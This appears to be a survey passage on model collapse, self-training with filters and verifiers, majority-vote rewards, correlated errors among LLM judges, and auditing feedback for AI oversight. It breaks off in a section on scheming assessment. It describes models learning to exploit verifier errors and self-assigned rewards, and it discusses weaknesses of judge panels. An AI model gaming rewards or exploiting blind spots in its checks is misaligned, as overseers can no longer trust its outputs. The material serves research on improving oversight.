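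The improvement could have come from longer training rather than from anything new in the synthetic stories. Each model trained on its data once, so a model with four sets of stories also trained for longer. In a version with a fifth of the original stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56. Adding three synthetic sets reduced this to 2.28, but training on the original stories three times reduced it to 1.99. Repeating the real data therefore worked better than adding synthetic data, even with less training.

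Keeping the data did not fully protect models that generated pictures of faces. Their error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### Harm from a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, which is that collapse can occur when only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic. They studied linear regression in which a fixed share $p$ of the data follows a slightly wrong rule. With enough data, the fitted rule is a weighted average of the true rule and the wrong one. It is therefore off by $p$ times the difference between them, and the expected squared error is roughly

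$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ the number of input variables, $n$ the number of data points, and $c^2$ the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. More data shrink the first term but not the second.

This is collapse in the sense that more data eventually stop helping, though the harm may be tiny. With 1 per cent synthetic data, the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of $c^2$, while with 50 per cent it is a quarter of $c^2$. The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Synthetic data slowed the improvement from more training text. The researchers did not observe a plateau, but they expected one on larger datasets.

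These results can be reconciled because the groups treat the data differently and "collapse" has more than one meaning. In their theory, Shumailov and colleagues discard the old data in every generation, so errors accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the original data, so errors stay bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues let the dataset grow but hold the synthetic share and its errors fixed, so the errors never average out. In the example of the mean, keeping all the data prevents collapse if collapse means that the error grows without limit, but not if it means that more data stop helping.

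Adding fresh real data in every generation does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one recurring source of error is enough to make models drift, even when they retrain on a mixture of fresh real data and their own samples. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

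### The dispute over the word "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some refer to any increase in error, others to error that grows without limit, and others to a loss of variety or of rare cases. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that keeping earlier data avoids collapse.

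Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers delete all their data after training each model. They also calculate how long total collapse, when only one possible output is left, would take in a simple mathematical model with replacement. The time is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its variety, so with the roughly quadrillion text fragments that may be available, developers could train trillions of models first. Rare content disappears long before total collapse. The researchers expect some of it to be lost in practice, but they do not know how much or how quickly.

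*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still makes the stronger claims that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. Recovery is impossible for a model that has lost a rare case and has no other source for it, but a developer who still has the original data can train again.

### Learning from data of unknown origin

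Developers may not know which of their data are real. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied a learner that receives new data in every round, of which an unmarked share $\alpha$ comes from its previous model. If the learner estimates a mean by averaging everything, and less than half the data are synthetic, its squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds. With a larger synthetic share, it falls in proportion to

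$$\frac{1}{t^{\,2(1-\alpha)}}$$

With 90 per cent synthetic data, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds, instead of twice as many.

Classification can go wrong permanently. Suppose a model learns which mushrooms are poisonous, but its first batch of data is missing one poisonous species, and it guesses that the species is edible. In later rounds, 60 per cent of the labels for that species are copies of the model's answer, and the rest are true. The standard method picks the rule that fits the most labels, so it keeps the wrong answer as long as the copies outnumber the true labels. There is a 20 per cent chance that the true labels never catch up. They would eventually catch up if less than half the labels were copies.

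Amin and colleagues found a better method. A synthetic label always agrees with the previous model, so any label that disagrees with that model must be true, and the learner can use the disagreements to find the model's mistakes. The method works for any synthetic share below 100 per cent. However, it relies on three conditions that web text does not meet: the true labels contain no mistakes, every synthetic label comes from the learner's own previous model, and the learner knows the synthetic share.

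### Models that train on one another's output

Text on the web comes from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent a group of models as a diagram with an arrow from each data source to every model that trains on it. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

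A model that trains only on its own output collapses. Another model that trains on that output collapses too, even if it also trains on a good source. A model can avoid collapse only if every source it learns from is stable or receives stable data, directly or through other models. A model that no longer changes counts as stable because its errors do not grow. This helps explain why developers can train a small model entirely on the output of a larger, fixed one.

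Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided the same Wikipedia text among the models in each group. In each round, the models wrote continuations of passages, and the researchers pooled and shuffled the results, then divided them among the models as training data for the next round.

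A single model did best over the first few rounds because it trained on all the real text. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly but improved. This may be partly because each model had trained on different articles, so the pooled text included facts missing from the other models' articles. The models also continued passages from the original articles in every round, so each round still used some real text.

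### Web data and current training

Wu and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic text has spread through the web and into benchmark datasets. It has also appeared in the answers of people paid to label data, so a developer who buys human feedback may get a model's judgement instead. The synthetic share of the web is hard to establish, partly because AI text is difficult to detect.

In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect synthetic text in whole collections rather than single documents. Their score combines the range of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. The score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from model families it had not been tested on.

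Legal, medical and computer text is often repetitive even when people write it, and a simple version of the threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. A more careful version came close to the intended rate. In a small training test, the researchers found no loss of accuracy from contamination, so they could not show that removing synthetic text helps. Removing too much text could also do harm.

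AI companies rarely publish exactly what is in their training data, but the available evidence suggests that they do not follow the replacement loop. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Meta trained three successive versions of Llama on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion text fragments, and that companies still have human text from before AI writing was common. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a mixture of natural text and rephrased versions of it did not necessarily hurt performance. Mixing in synthetic textbooks often did hurt performance, even when most of the mixture was natural text.

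The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of leading models. They are weaker evidence against the loss of rare content, because a model can get better at mathematics while forgetting a little-used dialect.

### What a model can gain from its own samples

A model's samples cannot contain more information about the world than the model's training data did. If $W$ is the fact in question, $D$ the training data and $S$ the samples, then

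$$I(W; S) \le I(W; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits. The inequality holds when the samples depend on the world only through the data. Sampling more, or training another model on the result, does not get round it. This is why the 4,900 generated points could not improve the estimate of the mean.

Training on samples can still change how a model uses the information it has. In the faces experiment, the model trained on all the accumulated data rarely drew glasses, but it could still reproduce them accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a more hopeful case, in which successive learners trained on generated data can settle on an organised set of patterns instead of degrading.

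Training a model on its own output can be useful. Suppose a model can multiply two large numbers correctly only by writing out every step. If it trains on the problems and its own final answers, it may learn to give the answer directly, even though the answers follow from rules it already knew. But if it gets some of the steps wrong, it will learn the wrong answers too, unless something outside the model, such as a calculator, can identify them.

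## Self-generated data that is filtered or scored

In many training methods, a model makes many attempts, a filter keeps some of them, and the next model trains on those. For example, a calculator can check a model's multiplications and discard the wrong ones before training. The filter's verdicts can add new information about the world, which the attempts themselves don't contain.

### Self-play and AlphaZero

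The best-known success is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules, without any human games. For each position, a neural network gave a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who would win. AlphaZero used these figures to decide which lines of play to search, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game improved both the network and later searches.

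AlphaZero generated all its own training data, and its first games were little better than random play. But the rules of the game determined who won, so if the network overrated an attack, that attack would lose. The opponent also improved at the same rate, which kept the games informative.

Language models can do something similar on tasks where answers can be checked exactly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. Absolute Zero sets its own programming tasks and runs code to get the right answers. LADDER practises integration, where finding a formula is hard but a computer can easily check it by comparing numerical values at a few points.

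### What each kind of scorer adds

Li and colleagues give a condition for when filtering can add knowledge. If $W$ is the fact in question, $D$ the existing training data, $V$ the scorer's verdicts and $M$ the new model, then

$$I(W; M) \le I(W; D) + I(W; V \mid D)$$

The last term is the information about the world that the verdicts add to the data. It is zero if the verdicts depend only on the model's own output. The table lists common scorers, starting with those that add the most information.

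| Scorer | What comes from outside the model | What training can end up reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | A correct verdict on every attempt | Anything that satisfies the rules, whether or not the rules capture the goal |
| Imperfect verifier | Mostly correct verdicts | Wrong answers that the verifier accepts |
| Another model | That model's knowledge | The other model's mistakes and preferences |
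| Written principles that the model applies | The principles | The model's misreadings of the principles |
| Agreement among the model's answers | Nothing | Its commonest answer |
| The model's own confidence | Nothing | Whatever it is already most confident about |

### How good an imperfect filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answered this for simple yes-or-no tasks with unlimited data. Let $e$ be the share of the model's labels that are wrong, $t$ the share of right labels that the filter keeps and $f$ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. The next model becomes perfectly accurate if

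$$e < \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

and gets everything wrong if $e$ is above this threshold. At the threshold, the filter keeps as many wrong labels as right ones. Without a filter the threshold is 50 per cent. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of right labels and 10 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 90 per cent, so a model could learn the task from labels that were 80 per cent wrong before filtering.

In one experiment, a small model produced many good answers that it could not identify. The model calculated the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its answer was accurate to within 1 per cent for 20 per cent of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60 per cent of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19 per cent.

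New models trained on up to 10 million of these answers without a filter did worse than the original model. Training only on the accurate answers nearly doubled accuracy. A filter that kept every accurate answer and about half of the inaccurate ones was roughly enough to match the original model.

The condition for reinforcement learning is less demanding because it compares attempts at the same problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training works as long as the verifier passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and that random errors mainly slow it down. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and mostly agree. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and a model's score on a maths test still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed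 only 30 per cent. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. A false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger may ruin training even if it is rare at first.

### From the model's errors to the verifier's

Repeated filtering removes the mistakes that the verifier catches and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 79 per cent are ordinary mistakes, and 1 per cent are mistakes of a kind that the verifier always accepts. The verifier accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the ordinary mistakes. In every round, the model learns to give each kind of answer as often as it appears among the accepted ones.

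| Round | Right | Ordinary mistakes | Mistakes the verifier always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| 50 | 9% | 0% | 91% |

The first few rounds work very well. After that, the ordinary mistakes are gone, and the verifier's small bias against right answers determines the outcome. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 27 to 99 per cent and might never suspect a problem.

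In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for models that estimate quantities. Their verifier accepts generated values that are close to its own estimate. For example, bags of flour weigh 500 g on average, but the verifier's estimate is 503 g, and it accepts only weights within 5 g of that. A model starts with an estimate of 490 g and generates many weights around it with a standard deviation of 5 g. Its next estimate is the average of the accepted weights, 500.1 g, which is very close to the true average. Further rounds move the estimate to 502.2 g, then 502.8 g, and eventually 503 g. In their theory, a stricter verifier changes how quickly the model reaches the verifier's estimate, but the model still ends up there.

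A biased verifier can still be very useful to a developer who starts with a poor model and stops retraining in time. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, the model produced digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, its digits got much worse.

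*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) limits how much a verifier can overestimate the average reward. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence between the outcomes according to the verifier and the true outcomes is at most $\varepsilon$, the measured average exceeds the true average by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 therefore allows an overestimate of up to 0.2. The limit holds only if the verifier stays that accurate as the model changes. In the table above, the verifier becomes less accurate because the model learns to give the answers on which the verifier is wrong.

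### Weak outside answers with an exact check

The prospects are much better if the check is never wrong. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, studied the following loop:

1. The model makes several attempts at each question, and an exact check looks for a right one.
2. An outside source, such as a person, answers the questions on which every attempt failed.
3. The next model trains on all the earlier data, the new answers that passed the check and the new outside answers, right or wrong.

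They proved that the model eventually answers almost every question in the set correctly if at least some fixed share of the outside answers is right. If that share is 5 per cent and the target is 99 per cent accuracy, their formula gives about 147 rounds, with about 384 attempts at each question per round for a set of 10,000 questions. If half the outside answers are right, 16 rounds are enough.

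Such poor answers are enough because a right answer only has to appear once in the model's training data. The model will then sometimes repeat that answer, and the check will mark it correct. The theorem covers only the questions in the training set, and it assumes a model that can fit its data perfectly.

Even with an exact check, stricter filtering is not always better. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyzes a regression model that adds random noise to its predictions and a verifier that accepts those within a distance $\delta$ of the truth. Without the noise, the accepted answers would be ones the model already gives, so training on them would change nothing. The noise makes some answers closer to the truth than the model's usual ones, and the filter can keep those.

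Halving $\delta$ cuts the squared error inherited from the old model roughly 16-fold if developers update all the model's parameters and the noise is large compared with both $\delta$ and the model's original error. But to save compute, developers often update only some of the parameters, and errors in the rest then act like extra noise in the accepted examples. Halving $\delta$ also halves the number of accepted examples, which leaves fewer to average out that noise, so tightening the filter too far can make predictions worse overall.

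### Other models and written principles

For most open-ended work, the scorer is another language model, and a more capable model is not necessarily a better filter. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then trained new copies of Llama-2 on a selection of them. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 picked articles that were easy to learn from, while Llama-3's probabilities were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's writing. The original model had not trained on many of the articles, so the experiment added outside information even when Llama-2 did the selecting.

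Adding more judges may help less than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives the scorer written principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The model first answers harmful requests, then criticises and rewrites its answers using a principle, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train a reward model. The method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* because a model makes the choices that people make in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the original version, people still labelled answers for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

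The principles add information from outside the model, but the model interprets them. If it has not learned that two medicines are dangerous together, a principle against harmful advice will not make it reject an answer that recommends both.

Li and colleagues say that a reference such as a constitution can keep self-training stable, as long as it stays fixed while the trained model changes. Their judge that ended up rejecting nearly everything had no fixed reference. Random inconsistency did less harm in another project, where a judge marked each answer against several criteria and 16 repeated markings agreed completely on only 24 per cent of the answers. Training with this judge still worked well on new kinds of task, because the disagreements had no consistent direction.

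A consistent pattern in the training data was more dangerous. Li and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct solutions, but all the correct examples came from a model that wrote at length and all the incorrect ones from a model that wrote tersely. The judge learned to rely on length and style. Its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics, and only a test with balanced examples exposed the problem.

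### The generation–verification gap

A model can also mark its own answers. This improves the next model only if the marking is good enough to raise the share of right answers in the training data. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call that improvement the *generation–verification gap*:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that answers, $g$ is the model that verifies, and $J$ is average accuracy. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose it is right 60 per cent of the time, and accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Then 75 per cent of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 15 points. The *relative gap* divides this by the room for improvement, which is 40 points, to give about 0.38.

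Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question. On maths problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every method of verification. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing used in pretraining. The gap was less predictable on other tasks.

| Task | Qwen-2 7B: accuracy | Gap, in points | Qwen-2 72B: accuracy | Gap, in points |
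|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 29.1% | 0.8 | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | 2.1% | −0.1 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the smaller model could not do this reliably. The larger model could, and filtering nearly tripled its accuracy. On trivia questions, a model that does not know the answer usually cannot recognise it either.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that the gap can also appear with facts. Eight models were taught invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it themselves, and when they were trained on unrelated material, they kept the ability to judge answers longer than the ability to produce them. The gap closed once they had seen a fact often enough. This may explain the trivia result, if Song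 and colleagues' models knew most facts either well or not at all. The tests also differ, because Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which are probably harder to reject than wrong answers from elsewhere.

When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model with this problem, used as a filter, would let out-of-date answers into the training data.

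The gap also shrinks when the process is repeated. Song and colleagues found that on school maths problems it fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. The models had probably rejected some unusual but right answers.

Self-marking can work well when checking is much easier than answering. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models trained to combine given numbers into a target number were rewarded according to their own verdicts on their answers. About 200 steps into training, the verdicts became less accurate as the models began to exploit them, but accuracy then recovered and true performance kept rising. One model that could already follow instructions well improved from just over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent.

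### Majority voting

A simpler method needs no verification. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the commonest one. He and colleagues work out how this changes the model's probability $p$ of giving that answer. If each update ran to completion, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}$$

where $k$ is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly developers penalise drift from the previous model. Real updates move only part of the way.

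For example, the model might answer question A correctly 40 per cent of the time and give each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. It might answer question B correctly 30 per cent of the time but give one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. With $k = 2$ and enough samples to identify the most common answer, the share of right answers changes as follows.

| Round | Question A | Question B |
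|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 3 | 84% | 7% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |

The model only has to give the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, even if it is right less than half the time. If 70 per cent of questions are like A and 30 per cent like B, training raises average accuracy from 37 per cent towards 70 per cent. A developer could get the same 70 per cent without training by taking a majority vote among the model's answers to each question. Training makes a single answer as good as a vote, but the model then almost never gives the right answer to question B. The title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to this danger.

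Some systems combine voting with a form of self-play. In R-Zero, one model sets problems and another solves each one several times. The solver is rewarded for answers that match its most common answer, and the problem-setter is rewarded most when about half of them do. This keeps the problems challenging, but unlike in chess, where the rules determine who wins, nothing independent of the models determines which answers are right.

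### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. tested voting on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with about 17,000 maths problems. At first, voting matched or beat training with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every setting they tried eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps. This collapse happens within one training run, unlike the loss of variety over several generations of models.

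They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence. One multiplied the probabilities of all the text fragments in an answer, which made the model write very short answers, since every extra fragment lowers the product. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the answer, and the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting and the remaining reward deteriorated more slowly.

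To see what such rewards change, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its main answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

The accuracy of the voted rewards depended heavily on the starting model. With a version of Qwen that had already trained on worked reasoning, more than 80 per cent of the voted rewards were correct throughout. With a pretrained Qwen model, almost none were correct by step 200, and a pretrained Llama model collapsed by step 40. Models that collapsed later also gained more from training with true answers. Developers can therefore use a short training run with voting to choose a starting model. Across seven models, this took less than a fifth as much generated text as full training and needed no answer key.

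Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Performance on other problems improved even when the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong, so the model was clearly not learning right answers from them. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes such early gains to learning the expected answer format.

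*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for why more problems make collapse more likely. In its simplified model, each problem has two possible answers and its own parameter, and all the problems share another parameter that moves every answer in the same direction. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a contribution from every problem. If the model leans slightly towards one answer overall, voting amplifies the lean while the model is unsure about most problems. The model collapses if the lean grows large enough before the individual answers settle.

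With three votes per problem, a model that gives its preferred answer with probability $p$ becomes more confident at an average rate proportional to

$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The lean grows while $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.79. The number of problems at which collapse sets in is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F_{\max}/F(p_0)\big)}$$

where $s$ is the size of the initial lean, $\lambda$ the strength of the shared parameter, $p_0$ the initial confidence and $F_{\max}$ the largest value of $F$, about 0.096. With $s = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, collapse sets in at about 660 problems if the initial confidence is 60 per cent, and at about 3,400 if it is 70 per cent.

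Ding tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than always predicting collapse. With a bonus for giving varied answers, the transformer stopped drifting towards a single answer but then collapsed in another way, and accuracy still fell.

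## Testing whether a feedback source is accurate enough

When researchers rewarded models for matching the majority vote among the models' own answers, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers noticed only because they had an answer key. Developers who supervise work beyond human judgement will not have one, so they have to infer a feedback source's accuracy in other ways.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, said that this difficulty had hardly begun to matter. People could still review what models did, and needed AI help mainly because there was so much to review. In 2026, however, AI wrote proofs that few people can follow.

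### Tasks with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing evaluators on tasks that specialists can judge but the evaluators cannot, as in a sandwiching experiment. If a new method raises non-specialists' agreement with specialists from 60 to 85 per cent, it clearly helps the non-specialists. Developers then have to assume that it would help specialists in the same way with tasks that they cannot judge themselves. That is uncertain, because non-specialists mostly lack knowledge that other people have written down and an AI assistant may have learned, whereas no specialist has written down the knowledge that all specialists lack.

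Developers can also plant errors in sound work and count how many the evaluator catches. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Suppose an evaluator catches 45 of 50 planted errors and also finds 18 real ones. If real errors are as likely to be caught as planted ones, there were 20 real errors and the evaluator missed two. If they are half as likely to be caught, there were 40 and the evaluator missed 22.

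Real errors may well be harder to catch than planted ones, because AI agents make mistakes that people would not think to plant. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for.

Another option is to test a model on research that people finished after its training data end, so that it cannot have read the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from such a project and comparing how well the agents continue it with how well people do. Older models can be tested on more projects because their training data end earlier. This test assumes that the questions people have answered resemble those they have not, and that the accepted answers are right. Accepted answers can be wrong. For example, a test based on the physics accepted in 1880 would have marked as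 correct the claim that light travels through an aether, which physicists later rejected.

### Checking a random sample

Developers can check a random sample of the source's verdicts on the real task instead of relying on substitute tasks. Each check, such as a week of expert review or a repeat of an experiment, has to be much more careful than the original verdict. Developers still have to assume these checks are right, but the checks may be wrong on a hard-to-supervise task.

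About 300 checked acceptances without an error are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of acceptances are false. If 1 per cent were false, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ checks would be $0.99^n$, so the developers need

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 checks. If they find one error, they need 473 checks in total, and if they find two, 628. Showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent are false takes almost 3,000 checks without an error. If the careful check itself misses half of all errors, 299 clean checks only show that fewer than 2 per cent of acceptances are false.

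These figures concern the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. To show that the evaluator accepts fewer than 1 per cent of wrong outputs, developers need 299 outputs known to be wrong, and the evaluator must reject them all. If one output in ten is wrong, finding that many takes about 3,000 careful checks.

A small labelled sample can also help correct the results of a cheap judge. Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and it passes 58 per cent of a large set of answers. If $p$ is the share of answers in the set that are right, then $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.58$, so $p$ is 60 per cent. If the judge instead passes 20 per cent of wrong answers, $p$ is only about 54 per cent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) therefore estimates the pass rates for right and wrong answers from a small labelled sample and uses them in a statistical test that limits the risk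 of a false alarm.

An audit result applies only to outputs like those in the sample, and over-optimisation changes the outputs. Suppose one accepted output in 1,000 contains a mistake that the evaluator always passes. A sample of 299 would miss it 74 per cent of the time, and repeated training could then make the mistake common, as in the earlier verifier example. Developers therefore need a new sample for each version of the model they want to rely on. If each check takes an expert a day, auditing 299 outputs from each of ten versions would take one expert about 13 years.

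### Why several judges may not help

If three independent judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, just like a single judge. The difference is larger for a developer who accepts only what all three judges approve. If each judge passes 10 per cent of wrong answers, independent judges would all pass one wrong answer in 1,000, while judges who err together would pass 100.

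Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

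Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Here it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge and about 94 per cent if the errors had been independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

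Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test of picking the better of two answers.

Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on maths problems with known answers. Every model failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents only 17 problems.

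Models also tend to overrate models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

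Choosing judges from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helps very little. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept a false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When the models' error rates are 10 per cent, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both accept a false claim from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving the error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0 per cent. In one of the researchers' experiments, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models' verdicts,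 that share rose slightly.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, and had them judge each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, so the rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. A model trained to be consistent could therefore pass and still make many mistakes.

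Another test is to change something about an answer that should not affect its score. If a panel of judges scores the same content higher when it appears in bullet points, the judges share a preference for formatting. *VoirDire* (2026) uses such changes to correct the combined scores of several judges, because it is impossible to tell from scores alone whether judges agree about quality or share a bias. Its corrections raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on yes-or-no and preference tasks. However, the test can only find biases that somebody has thought to test for.

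### The case against relying on automated safety research

AI safety research would place especially high demands on a feedback source. One plan for safely building systems more capable than people is to have AI agents do this research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. Before using a new generation, developers would need an overall safety assessment that estimates the chance that it is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research were scheming.

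Their argument starts with two hard-to-supervise tasks. The first is judging how far the results of substitute tests, such as tests of honesty, apply to real use. Researchers have to rely on these tests because they cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. The second task is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors may have a common cause.

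Suppose a model initially seems 50 per cent likely to be scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is false and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times higher. Each paper could be sound assuming the theory is true, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

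People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
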